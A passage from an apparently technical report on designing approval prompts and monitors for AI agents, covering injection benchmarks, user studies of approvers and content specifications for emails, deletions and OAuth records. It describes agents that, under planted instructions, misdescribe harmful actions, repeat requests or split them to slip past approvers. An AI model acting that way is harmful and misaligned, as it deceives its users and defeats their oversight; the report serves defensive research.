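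In Anthropic's auto mode, by contrast, the classifier did worse on a set of actions that went beyond the user's instructions when it also read the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls. Anthropic suspects that the agent's framing influenced the decision and that a shorter record is easier to read. The two findings are compatible because that classifier read the agent's messages from throughout a session, whereas the card contains one short statement with a warning label.

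Anthropic also tried giving the classifier only the tool calls, without the user's messages. This version missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked some actions that users had plainly asked for. An approver needs both the user's request and the recorded action to check whether they match. The approval prompt may therefore need to show the request, even to a person who typed it an hour ago, as well as to a colleague who never saw it.

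Kodathala and colleagues examined the explanation again with simulated approvers. They used AgentDojo, a public benchmark that combines ordinary agent tasks with harmful instructions planted in the material the agent reads. In 609 such combinations, the agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting the harmful action. The table shows the share of harmful actions that went through:

| Simulated approver | Agent's description | Payee and amount only | Full card with explanation | Full card without explanation |
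|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares what the prompt shows with the task | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Believes the agent's text whenever it appears | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

Adding recorded facts to the prompt did nothing to protect an approver who believes the agent, as long as the prompt also included the agent's text. The prompt with only the payee and amount protected that approver better than the full card with an explanation, because it contained none of the agent's text. This approver is a deliberate worst case, and real people would fall somewhere between the two rows. Nobody has measured where, so leaving the explanation out is the safer default for approvers who are likely to skim.

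The 0.03 that remained even for the careful approver came from actions that the gateway's rules allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

### The cost of showing only payee and amount

Kodathala and colleagues also built a simulated approver that looks at the title, targets, amount and warnings, and overlooks differences at rates the researchers chose. For example, it misses a changed name in an email address 20% of the time and a plainly different web host 5% of the time.

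With this approver and honest descriptions from the agent, harmful actions went through at a rate of 0.20 when the prompt showed only payee and amount, and 0.06 when it showed the full card. The gateway bound every argument in both versions, so the difference came from the display. The shorter prompt omitted an email's subject, text and any extra recipient. With that prompt, the treasurer's signature would have covered the unknown address, but the treasurer would not have seen it.

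This only partly tests whether payee and amount, the two facts dynamic linking requires, are enough. Besides banking, the AgentDojo tasks cover office work, travel and workplace chat, and a prompt designed for payments is poorly suited to actions such as sending an email. The approver that compares everything on the screen let through 1% of harmful actions in the banking tasks when shown only payee and amount, and 0% when shown the full card. In the travel tasks, it let through 4% and 0%, respectively.

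The results give little reason to lengthen a bank's prompt that only has to stop diverted payments, but good reason not to reuse that prompt for an agent that also sends messages or books trips. They do not settle the coffee machine case, where the missing facts were the subscription's terms.

### A second device and repeated requests

In most of these tests, the card appeared on the user's phone. Kodathala and colleagues also tried a version in which trusted software showed the same card on the agent's own computer, without a phone or a signature. The two versions gave the same results in all the AgentDojo tests and in 137 of 140 comparisons from the researchers' own scenarios, so the second device added no measurable benefit.

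The three exceptions came from standing approvals, which only the phone version offered. They helped the imperfect reader, who had fewer chances to overlook a changed recipient. With an approver that sometimes says yes without reading, they raised the rate of harmful actions from 0.30 to 0.70, because one careless yes also covered later actions.

None of the experiments tampered with the computer's display, so they could hardly have shown a benefit from the phone. A phone should help if malicious software controls that display. The phone's signature also lets an outsider check later which action the user's device approved, but neither advantage makes the card easier to understand.

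Repeated requests remained a serious problem. If an approver overlooks the harm in a request with probability q, and each request is independent, the chance of approving at least one of n harmful requests is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 0.2, the chance of at least one approval is 0.49 after three requests and more than 0.99 after thirty. The gateway limits the number of requests, n, by allowing one pending card per session and locking the agent out after three refusals, among other measures. Repeated requests succeeded against the imperfect reader every time without these limits, and at rates of 0.45 to 0.60 with them. A system therefore needs both a better card to lower q and limits to lower n.

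Prompting less often did not clearly solve the problem either. The researchers simulated approvers who become more likely to say yes with each prompt in a session. Harmful actions succeeded in 0.62 of sessions when the gateway never prompted, 0.35 when it always prompted, and 0.31 when it prompted only about amounts and new payees. Actions that no longer triggered a prompt accounted for 0.25 of that 0.31. The ranking of these policies changed when the researchers assumed a different rate of fatigue, so the simulation cannot identify the best one.

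### When the recorded call is not enough

An agent that operates a web browser may record a call such as a click on button 7, which doesn't tell the user what the click will do. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt built from the form that the click would submit, including its recipient, amount and destination. The design also tracks whether these values came from the user's instruction or from the web page, which would help with a doctored invoice. In the paper's tests, harmful actions succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without the card, depending on the model, and never with it. A program again stood in for the user, so the result shows that the card contained enough information to refuse harmful actions but doesn't show whether people would use it.

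Even an accurate record of a shell command, such as "python3 setup.py", may not show what the command does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated workspace before deciding whether to keep the results. A language model receives the user's task and a short report of the files the command changed, the secrets it read and the connections it attempted. If the model refuses, Caper restores the workspace to its earlier state.

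The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, each paired with a harmless task that used the same request and command. Caper let harm through in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. It blocked 1.0% of the harmless tasks. Approvers that read only the text tended to block both tasks in a pair or neither. The researchers wrote this benchmark themselves, but Caper also did best on a separate set of 682 tasks, where harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and at least 14.8% with the other systems.

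Caper cannot rehearse a payment or an email in the same way, because neither can be taken back once it has left the computer. It therefore disconnects the workspace from the network and reports only the attempt to connect. For these actions, the approver still depends on a description built from the recorded call.

A record of one call also leaves out what happened before it. In the outside auditor example, a trusted card would not show that report.csv contained raw invoice rows. Hossain and colleagues tested prompts that include this history, with people as the approvers.

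## A user study of how much an approval prompt shows

In the outside auditor example, an agent asks to send report.csv to an auditor who is allowed to receive only summary totals. The request looks harmless because the call's arguments don't show that the agent built the file from raw invoice rows.

Hossain and colleagues designed a prompt called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which supplies this fact, and compared it with three other prompts in a study of 80 people. Unlike the tests with language models, this study measured what people do when a prompt contains more facts.

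### Provenance as a material detail

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines lineage as the record of where data came from, how it was changed and where it went. Provenance includes lineage but also covers who created the data, under what authority, and whether to trust it. Lineage is enough for the auditor's file, because the user only needs to know that raw rows went into it. The owner who pays the print shop needs provenance, because an account number from a signed contract deserves more trust than one from an email attachment.

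Approvers can easily miss both. The software practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied understood agents mainly through what they could observe and review, and were less sure how agents used data out of their view. Consent mechanisms add to the problem. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, they traditionally assume that a person agrees to one action and that the consent ends once that action takes place. In the auditor example, no single action looks wrong, so a reviewer can recognize the violation only by relating the request to earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, as opposed to a local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, which is evident from the call itself.

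To detect cumulative violations, their system records each tool call with its actual arguments and effects, and tracks which files came from which. If the agent writes a file z′ after reading inputs z₁ to zₖ, the new file inherits the ancestry L of every input:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The rule is cautious, because an agent may read a file without copying anything from it. The rule alone also can't distinguish the permitted file from the forbidden one, because a file of totals also descends from the raw rows the agent adds up. The sample prompt's wording, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", would be true of both files. "This file contains individual invoice rows, not just totals" would be clearer.

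The user could discover the same thing by opening report.csv, but not if the agent has compressed or encoded the data. *Options, Not Clicks* gives the example of an agent that finds a sensitive file outside the project folder, compresses it and tries to email the archive. The paper's system applies the file's sensitivity label to the archive too. If the user has already ruled out sending such files to outsiders, the system blocks the email without asking.

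For permitted emails, the same system offers standing approvals that limit both where the attachment comes from and who receives it. In a test, 16 people chose these limited approvals 3.5 times as often as they chose unlimited ones in an ordinary dialog, and 15 of them preferred the new system. This suggests that people will use provenance when a prompt offers it as a choice, though their preference doesn't show that the prompt helps them catch harmful requests.

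### Four principles for the prompt

Hossain and colleagues derived the ledger from four principles:

1. **Restate the user's intent.** The prompt quotes the original restriction, "summary totals only", so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
2. **Bind the review to the exact action.** The prompt shows the tool, file and recipient as the monitor recorded them, and the system checks again if the arguments change after the review.
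3. **Compose the consequence.** One statement above the buttons connects the earlier steps to the pending one: the attachment comes from raw invoice rows, and sending it would give it to the auditor.
4. **Keep every claim checkable.** The reviewer can open the recorded events behind the statement, and the prompt shows missing evidence as missing.

The statement describes the effect but does not call it a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the effect with the restriction. That seems right when a restriction is open to interpretation. For example, a user who wrote "summary totals only" might be happy for the auditor to see one disputed invoice.

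### Four prompts and 960 decisions

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each prompt. After two practice rounds, each person approved or refused 12 requests, half of them harmful, for 960 decisions in all. The tasks involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps.

The first prompt gave a short description of the action, and the second added the exact arguments. The third added the user's original restriction and a full log of events in time order. The ledger contained the same facts as this log, organized around the action's consequence.

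| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Harmful approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first prompt to the last, and 22.5 of those points came from adding facts. Hossain and colleagues give no interval for the 22.5-point drop, but the uncertainty in their comparison of the last two prompts was about 12 points either way. If the uncertainty was similar for the 22.5-point drop, that drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The two steps within it, of 11.7 and 10.8 points, are less certain.

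The study can't show how much provenance contributed by itself, because the third prompt added the restriction and the history together, and reviewers needed both to recognize the problem with report.csv. The participants were also reviewing someone else's task. A user who had typed "summary totals only" ten minutes earlier might gain less from seeing it again, while a colleague who approves requests for a whole department would depend on seeing it.

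### Comparing the ledger with the full history

Participants approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for task type, workflow length, request order, and differences between participants and scenarios, the researchers estimated a difference of −7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from −19.7 to 3.8. Given the data and their model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the ledger's true effect lies between preventing almost 20 harmful approvals per 100 harmful requests and causing about four more.

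The result therefore leaves open whether the ledger is safer than the log. If we treat the estimate as roughly normally distributed, the probability that the ledger reduces harmful approvals at all is about 90%. That is a reason to try the design and run a larger study, but it doesn't prove that organizing the facts helps. The researchers also did not preregister their analyses (publicly commit to them before seeing the data), and they describe the results as exploratory.

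The adjusted gain in comprehension was also uncertain, at 5.1 points (interval −4.1 to 14.8). The evidence on speed is slightly firmer. Reviewers took about 5.4 seconds less with the ledger than with the log, and the interval (0.1 to 11.0 seconds) just excludes zero.

### The cost of a fuller prompt

Participants took twice as long to answer prompts with the ledger as with the short description. Their average workload score was 27.3 with the short description, 43.0 with the ledger and 44.3 with the full log, so organizing the evidence barely reduced the effort of reading it. They also refused 17 of 120 harmless requests with the ledger, compared with 10 with the short description.

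These drawbacks matter more when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful and reviewers behave as they did in the study. Showing them the ledger instead of the short description would stop about three more harmful actions. It would also block about 58 more harmless ones and add nearly five hours of reading, or about an hour and a half for each additional harmful action stopped. The ledger is worth the extra reading and blocked actions if the harm is a leak of customer records, but not if it is a misfiled calendar entry.

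The ledger had the highest overall accuracy, at 80.8%, but only because half of the requests were harmful. If 10 in 1,000 were harmful, reviewers would be right about 91% of the time with the short description and about 86% with the ledger, because accuracy would depend almost entirely on how they judged harmless requests. Real reviewers would probably also behave differently, since people who seldom see a harmful request tend to approve without reading.

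### Long chains of files

In some scenarios the harm depended on a chain of several files or steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 harmful requests in these scenarios with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log. The groups are too small to show that the ledger fails on such chains, but the result is disappointing because reviewers most need help with these cases.

Hossain and colleagues think one sentence may compress a long chain too much, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation. Those could also become hard to read. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes a test in which eight people used source passages to check a language model's answers. They found the passages useful, but large sets were hard to interpret even when every passage was needed.

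Another option is to ask earlier, when there is less history to explain. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes confirmation at the end as the dominant practice among current agents. According to Salerno and colleagues, the 48 participants in that study preferred confirming at intermediate points. A prompt when the agent copied invoice rows into report.csv could have stated the problem in one step. But copying rows into a local file is often harmless, so asking every time would add many unnecessary prompts.

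### How well the monitor finds the facts

The user study assumed that every statement on the screen was correct. In a real product, the monitor must first determine the consequence, which Hossain and colleagues tested separately, without participants. The monitor labels a pending action as allowed, violation, or unknown if its record is incomplete.

They gave it 120 harmful actions and 120 matching harmless ones. It flagged 107 of the harmful actions (89.2%), missed seven, and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised five false alarms, so 95.5% of its alerts were correct. It found 95.0% of local violations and 86.2% of cumulative ones. The 240 cases were scripted variants of only 24 pairs of scenarios, so these percentages are less precise than they look.

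The researchers then removed parts of the monitor to see which ones mattered:

| Version of the monitor | Cumulative violations found |
|---|---|
| Complete | 86.2% |
| Without links between files | 60.0% |
| Without comparison to the user's restriction | 37.5% |
| Without a record built up over earlier steps | 20.0% |

Without the user's restriction, false alarms also rose from 5 to 15. A general warning that an action involves sensitive data is a weak substitute for stating what this user prohibited.

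The monitor's misses could cancel much of the ledger's advantage. If reviewers approve 24.2% of the harmful requests that the monitor identifies, and approve the other 13 in 120 as often as they approve harmless requests, the overall approval rate for harmful requests would be about 31%, close to the 32.5% for the plain log. This estimate is rough because it combines two separate tests. It may be too high, since in the six unknown cases a prompt could at least state that evidence was missing.

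The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In runs with planted attacks, blocking cut the number of harmful actions that took effect from 52 to 6 of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another, while each agent completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks. Both agents used small open models, and stronger ones might behave differently. The results also depended heavily on how well the monitor covered the agent's tools. When it received only part of the record, it found 63.8% of cumulative violations, and blocking every unknown case cut the completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a person instead and stating what evidence is missing.

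### People overseeing everyday tasks

Several other studies have examined people who supervise agents, but most did not vary the facts in the prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compared individual prompts with user-written rules, and included seven actions that went beyond the user's request. The published figures imply that about 40% of these actions went through when participants answered a prompt for every action, and about 60% when they had first written rules. Many people can therefore still approve actions they never asked for, even when a prompt describes the action.

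Users may also accept an agent's work when they can see everything relevant. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024), participants drafted a reply to a message and then compared it with an agent's. Because many preferred the agent's reply or considered both good, harmful disclosure rose from 15.7% to 55.0%. The screen showed the agent's full reply, but participants may not have noticed the private details or may not have minded them. A prompt can correct only the failure to notice.

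*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports a study in which 22 people used websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes, and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator using them. When overseeing the agent, participants avoided 10 of the 16 designs more often than when working alone, and two less often. For example, the avoidance rate for bad default settings rose from 33.3% to 80.0%. But they were slightly less likely to notice that a page was manipulative, because they watched what the agent clicked and ignored the rest of the page; one participant had not seen the other products.

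An approval prompt such as "Buy these bin bags for €6?" can be accurate and still leave out a better option. The participants wanted to know what the agent had checked, such as fees, privacy terms and other options. A doctor must tell a patient about reasonable alternatives, and a shopping prompt could likewise list the ones the agent rejected.

### Clearer traces and false confidence

Making an agent's work easier to review can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype. In the first, one participant asked the agent to put a pizza in an online basket. The agent's log listed three items, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two.

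For the last study, the researchers built an interface that listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to screenshots. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with this interface and 35 of 48 with the ordinary trace. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took about 230 seconds with the interface and 271 with the trace. But when they mistook a wrong answer for a right one, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the interface and 3.64 with the trace. The size of this increase is very uncertain because the study had so few participants, but it is worrying for anyone designing a summary.

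The source of the marks probably contributed, because the researchers based them on the agent's own reasoning. If the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. The ledger takes its facts from recorded events, and participants' confidence matched their accuracy better with it than with the log. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the actual result, was 0.143 with the ledger and 0.164 with the log (lower is better). The two findings are compatible, since the ledger's statements were all correct.

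False confidence also appears without a special interface. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, but participants still left 43 of 71 such defects unresolved. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into repairs.

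Seeing one failure helped participants catch hidden defects only briefly, if at all. They caught 12 of 24 when the previous task had failed visibly, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. Designers therefore can't count on one visible failure to keep users alert.

Explanations and warnings can have a similar effect on confidence. In an experiment on AI advice reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations raised people's confidence, but their accuracy stayed about the same (48.8% compared with 49.8%). *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that only 8.6% of people noticed a problem when a deceptive agent came with a basic notice, and that those who missed the problem despite stronger warnings often trusted the agent more afterwards.

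Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that their consequence statement could mislead people in the same way if the monitor got it wrong. They propose testing this by showing reviewers deliberately false or incomplete statements and counting how many they notice. Links to the evidence would help only reviewers who open them, so the test should also record how often reviewers open them.

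## Writing a content specification for an agent's actions

A team building a general-purpose agent can't just copy its list of required facts from one of these cases, because each list suits a narrower job. The table compares them. "Required" means that a law, a protocol or a fixed part of the design puts the fact in the prompt or in the record that the approver signs.

| Fact | Required in (supplied by) | Optional or recommended in (supplied by) |
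|---|---|---|
| Action | EU orders (trader), AP2 (merchant), Ethereum (descriptor's author), coding agents (runtime), trusted card (gateway), consent ledger (monitor) | – |
| Target | EU payments (bank), AP2 (agent), hospital prompts (patient's record), trusted card (gateway), consent ledger (monitor) | Ethereum (transaction), MCP (tool call) |
| Amount or quantity | EU orders (trader), EU payments (bank), AP2 (agent), trusted card (gateway) | Ethereum (transaction), MCP (tool call) |
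| Data disclosed | Trusted card (gateway), consent ledger (monitor) | MCP (tool call) |
| Source account | AP2 (agent) | – |
| Recurrence | EU orders (trader) | AP2 standing approvals (agent) |
| Reversibility | EU orders, in part (trader) | Design guidance for tools (developer) |
| Expiry of the request | Trusted card (gateway) | AP2 (agent) |
| Provenance | Consent ledger (monitor), trusted card (agent, marked as unverified) | – |
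| Limits of a standing approval | AP2 (agent), trusted card (gateway), coding agents, in part (runtime) | – |

Each list reflects the mistake its designers wanted to catch. Banks worry about diverted money, so their prompts need the amount and payee, while hospitals worry about mixing up patients. The lists also depend on what the supplier can vouch for and what the approver already knows. For example, the hospital prompt could leave out the drug because the clinician was about to choose it.

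Reversibility is almost missing from the table, although it would affect whether many people approve an action. One reason may be that it hardly varies within a single system. Every transfer on Ethereum is final, so a line about reversibility would be the same on every transfer prompt. But an agent may archive an email in one step and delete a database in the next, and its user may not know which can be undone. The Cloudscape Design System, which covers many kinds of tools, does recommend telling users whether they can reverse a change.

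### A procedure in five steps

Developers can write a content specification for each kind of action as follows:

1. Name the effect of the action.
2. List the facts whose change could change an informed approver's answer.
3. Name an authoritative source for each fact.
4. Decide what happens when a fact is unknown.
5. Bind the approval to the recorded action.

For the first step, "three people receive a copy of this file" is a better starting point than "run send_email". Technical labels can mislead developers. In *Payment Authorisation in EUDI Wallets*, Chandran, Lundin and Padayatti (2026) describe the payment screens that their company, iGrant.io, built for the EU's digital identity wallet. They warn against using the settlement method to tell instant payments from scheduled ones, because a payment by the standard method can still run immediately. Their wallet shows a "scheduled for" line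 only if the payment has a future date.

They also object that the wallet's technical specification uses one transaction type for both logins and sensitive changes, such as raising a daily limit from €1,000 to €10,000. A wallet can't show a suitable screen for each without interpreting free text, so they have proposed two types. If two effects require a prompt to show different facts, each effect needs its own specification.

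In the second step, the developer applies the materiality test by starting with an action the user would approve, changing one fact at a time, and asking whether the user might then refuse. Testing facts one at a time can miss combinations. A user might approve sending a price list to an outsider or customer data to a colleague, but refuse to send customer data to an outsider. Developers should therefore also change facts in pairs, which is manageable because ten facts make only 45 pairs. The list of facts should include those that the tool call leaves out, such as a default right to delete files in a shared folder.

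An authoritative source is correct even if the agent is mistaken or has been misled by an attacker. The recorded call is authoritative for what the agent is trying to do, but not for who owns an email address or how many records match a filter. Those facts can come from a staff directory and a database, provided the agent cannot edit them. An agent that can add contacts to the directory could save a stranger's address under a colleague's name. If the agent is the only source for a fact, the prompt should present that fact as the agent's claim.

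The fourth step must distinguish information the system could not find from information that does not exist. For a payment mandate with no dates, iGrant.io's wallet shows "Merchant may charge at any time", because the user needs to know there is no end date. If the mandate had an end date that the wallet failed to load, that sentence would be wrong.

When a fact is unknown, the system can refuse the action, or it can ask the user to approve it and state what is missing. Refusing makes sense when nobody could sensibly agree without the fact, as with the payee. In other cases a warning may be enough. For example, under Ethereum's ERC-7730 standard, a wallet that cannot identify a token should show the raw number with an "Unknown token" warning.

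A prompt should not replace a strange value with a more ordinary one. If a request contains an implausible number of payments, such as 3,711, iGrant.io's wallet shows "Ongoing" instead, so the user presumably signs a number that the screen did not show. Rejecting the request or showing the number with a warning would be safer.

Binding has to cover the things a call refers to as well as its text. The text of a call that attaches report.pdf stays the same if someone replaces the file, so the system should store a hash of the file and check it again before sending. Kodathala and colleagues cite a report of approvals in which a symbolic link (a file name that points to another file) led somewhere other than the dialog had shown.

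Each approval should also work only once. In one audit of agent runtimes, five approval methods ran an approved action twice if someone restored the run to an earlier state and resumed it.

### An email to three people

A sales manager tells an agent, "Email the October sales report to Amir, Beth and Carlos." The agent writes a message and attaches october-sales.xlsx. Sending the message gives three people a copy of the file, which they can keep and pass on.

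| Required fact | Value in this request | Source | If unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Email one file | Recorded call | Refuse |
| All recipients, including hidden copies | Amir Khan, Beth Olsen, carlos@northlake.example | Recorded call for addresses, staff directory for names | Show the address without a name |
| Recipients outside the company | Carlos | Staff directory | Treat as outside |
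| File | october-sales.xlsx, saved at 9:40 | File store | Refuse |
| Personal data in the file | 412 customers' phone numbers, on a hidden sheet | File scanner | Show "not checked" |
| Message | The full text | Recorded call | Refuse |
| Sending account | The sales team's shared account | Mail system | Refuse |
| Can the user undo it? | No | Mail system | Show "no" |
| User's request | "Email the October sales report to Amir, Beth and Carlos" | User's message | Refuse |
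| Expiry | 10:10 | Runtime | Refuse |

The specification consists of every column except the values, and it stays the same for all emails with an attachment. The system fills in the values for each request.

The hidden sheet is the fact most likely to change the manager's answer, but the tool call doesn't show it. A scanner can miss things, so if it finds nothing, the prompt should read "no phone numbers found", not "no personal data". The specification leaves out the file's size and the mail server because hardly anyone would reject the email because of either one.

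The manager might want to send the file to Amir and Beth but not to Carlos. If the prompt lets the manager remove Carlos, the result is a different action, so the system should record the new call and bind the approval to it.

### Deleting 2,400 customer records

The owner of an online shop tells an agent, "Remove customers who haven't ordered in five years." The agent's call contains a filter on the date of the last order but not the number of records that match, so the software has to run the filter and count them before it can ask for approval.

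| Required fact | Value in this request | Source | If unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Delete customer records | Recorded call | Refuse |
| System | Live customer database | Database connection | Refuse |
| Quantity | 2,400 of 61,000 records | Database | Refuse |
| Selection | No order in five years | Recorded filter | Refuse |
| Exceptions | 38 customers with unpaid invoices | Billing system | Show "unpaid invoices not checked" |
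| Other data lost | Order histories and support messages | Database's deletion rules | Refuse |
| Can the user undo it? | Yes, from a backup, for 30 days | Backup system | Show "no" |
| Other deletions today | None | Activity log | Refuse |
| User's request | "Remove customers who haven't ordered in five years" | User's message | Refuse |
| Expiry | 10:30 | Runtime | Refuse |

The total of 61,000 gives the owner a sense of scale, since losing 2,400 records out of 2,500 would be much more alarming. The owner can't read 2,400 names, and a random sample would not help much. The chance that a sample of ten includes at least one of the 38 customers with unpaid invoices is about

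1 − (1 − 38/2,400)¹⁰ ≈ 0.15.

A direct check of the billing system finds all 38, so the specification should name the exceptions that matter and require the software to check for them.

The matching records may change while the owner decides. More customers may pass the five-year mark, and a customer on the list may place an order. The system should therefore delete only the records that the owner approved and that still match the filter when the deletion runs.

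An agent could also split the job into 24 requests of 100 records, each of which looks minor. The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built counts all of a user's changes over ten minutes and requires a new approval after five actions or $200. If the new prompt showed only "Delete 100 records?", the owner would not know about the earlier deletions, so the specification requires the prompt to show the day's other deletions.

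### Rules for rendering the facts

The German interior ministry (BMI)'s *Architecture proposal* for a national identity wallet also separates content from rendering. It requires the wallet to show who is requesting data, which data they want and what they want it for, but presents its screen designs only as examples.

Four rules keep the rendering from undoing the specification:

1. The prompt must not hide or cut off any required fact.
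2. Actions that differ in a required fact must look or sound different.
3. The prompt must label the agent's description as the agent's.
4. Wording and layout may vary by device, language and disability, as long as the prompt follows the other rules.

Scrolling is acceptable if the approve button comes after the last required fact. If the facts don't fit on a device at all, as on a watch, the system should send the prompt to another device instead of shortening it. According to Chandran and colleagues, the EU wallet must show a bank's description of a sensitive action in full and unchanged.

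Rounding and translation can make different actions look the same. The EU wallet receives payment frequencies as codes, and iGrant.io turns TWMN into "Twice a month" and TOWK into "Every two weeks". A careless translator might use one phrase for both, but the first means 24 payments a year and the second usually means 26. In speech, "Carlos" and "Karlos" sound alike, so a spoken prompt may need to spell a name or include the person's employer.

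For users with disabilities, the Cloudscape Design System tells designers to convey a request's outcome in text, not by colour alone. It advises against words such as "above", which may mean nothing to someone using a screen reader. For a one-time approval, keyboard focus should start on the heading, not the approve button, so a stray press of Enter doesn't approve the action.

On a phone, the deletion record could look like this:

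```
DELETE 2,400 CUSTOMER RECORDS?

From        Live customer database (61,000 records)
Which       Customers with no order in five years
Includes    38 customers with unpaid invoices
Also lost   Their order histories and support messages
Undo        From a backup, for 30 days
Today       No other deletions
You asked   "Remove customers who haven't ordered
            in five years"
Expires     10:30

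[Keep records]     [Delete 2,400 records]

Agent's explanation (not checked)  >
```

A voice assistant could present the same record as follows:

> The agent wants to delete 2,400 of your 61,000 customer records from the live database. They belong to customers who haven't ordered in five years. Thirty-eight of these customers have unpaid invoices. You would also lose their order histories and support messages. You can restore everything from a backup for 30 days. There have been no other deletions today. You asked the agent to "remove customers who haven't ordered in five years". This request expires at half past ten. To approve, say "delete 2,400 records". To refuse, say "keep them". To hear this again, say "repeat".

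The spoken version takes about 40 seconds. The assistant should not accept an approval until it has read out the last fact, but the owner should be able to refuse at any time. Having to say the number may make the owner less likely to approve by reflex, much as typing a patient's details helped clinicians, but nobody has tested this for speech. The spoken version omits the agent's explanation. The assistant could read it on request, after saying that nobody has checked it.

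### Where content ends and layout begins

Layout can affect safety too. A line about unpaid invoices in small grey type would follow all four rendering rules, but many people would probably miss it. However, the ledger's advantage over a log of the same facts was uncertain.

The content specification should leave out layout, even though a prompt that includes every required fact can still fail. Developers can show without user tests that a prompt omits a required fact, but they have to test whether larger type or a different order helps, because that depends on the device and the people using it. A specification that fixed the layout of the phone card would also be useless for spoken prompts.

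A difference in wording belongs in the content specification if it would change what the approver thinks will happen. For example, the prompt must tell the user that a payment mandate lets a merchant start each charge. Chandran and colleagues also put the merchant's name above the amount on their mandate screens, but that is a layout choice and falls outside the specification.

The specification should also require the prompt to state any effect that an approver could otherwise work out only by combining several facts. For example, it should require the sentence connecting the auditor's file with the raw invoice rows. Hossain and colleagues count that sentence as organization, but an approver who misses the connection doesn't know what sending the file would do.

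Designers can then use user tests to improve the order, emphasis and grouping without changing the specification. If people keep overlooking a fact however the prompt displays it, the system needs another safeguard for it, such as a fixed limit.

### An existing format for the records

Developers can use an existing format for such records. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. An authorization server asks the user to approve the access and then issues the permission. Applications originally described the access they wanted with short labels called scopes, which can express "read my profile" but not "pay €45 to Merchant A".

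The internet standard RFC 9396, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, adds a list of structured records called authorization_details. The customer deletion could look like this:

```
{
  "type": "customer_deletion",
  "locations": ["live-customer-database"],
  "actions": ["delete"],
  "datatypes": ["customers", "orders", "support_messages"],
  "identifier": "selection-7f3a",
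  "customer_count": 2400,
  "with_unpaid_invoices": 38,
  "restorable_days": 30
}
```

Every record must have a type, which determines what other fields it may contain. Locations, actions, datatypes and identifier are common fields from the standard, and the record's last three fields are specific to this example. The identifier points to the stored list of 2,400 customers.

The server must reject a record that has an unknown type, lacks a required field, or contains an unknown field or an invalid value. When the server asks for consent, it must show everything the application has requested, including any old-style scopes. It must also pass the approved details to the system that carries out the action, so that system can enforce them.

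A record requests every combination of the values in its common fields. A record with the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos" requests all four combinations, including permission to change contacts. An application that only needs to read contacts and change photos has to send two records. A prompt that printed the actions and data types as two lists side by side would not make it clear that the request covers every combination.

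An agent that requests access through OAuth writes the record itself, so the server should not trust its count of customers. The standard lets the server add facts during the approval if the type's definition allows it. Lodderstedt and colleagues give the example of an application that requests access to bank accounts without knowing which ones the user has. The user picks the accounts, and the server adds them to the record. Similarly, the agent could send only the action and the selection, and the server could add the count, the unpaid invoices and the backup period.

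The standard leaves the display to each deployment and has no standard fields for a fact's source or for what to do if the fact is unknown. Developers can put both in their definition of the type. However, *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) points out that RFC 9396 has no standard way to describe a type to other software, and proposes one. Some products have their own solution. For example, a wallet described in walt.id's *Transaction Data Profiles* stores a display name and a list of fields for each transaction type, and rejects unrecognized types.

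The record may also pass through the user's browser on its way to the server. If a change to the record would matter, the application must protect it, for example by signing it.

A complete prompt can create a privacy risk. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe an attacker who copies someone's encrypted request, opens it on the attacker's own device and reads the details on the approval screen. The countermeasures they suggest include showing only part of the data and checking that the right user has logged in. The login check is better for an approval prompt, because showing only part of the data could hide a required fact.

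### Tests for developers

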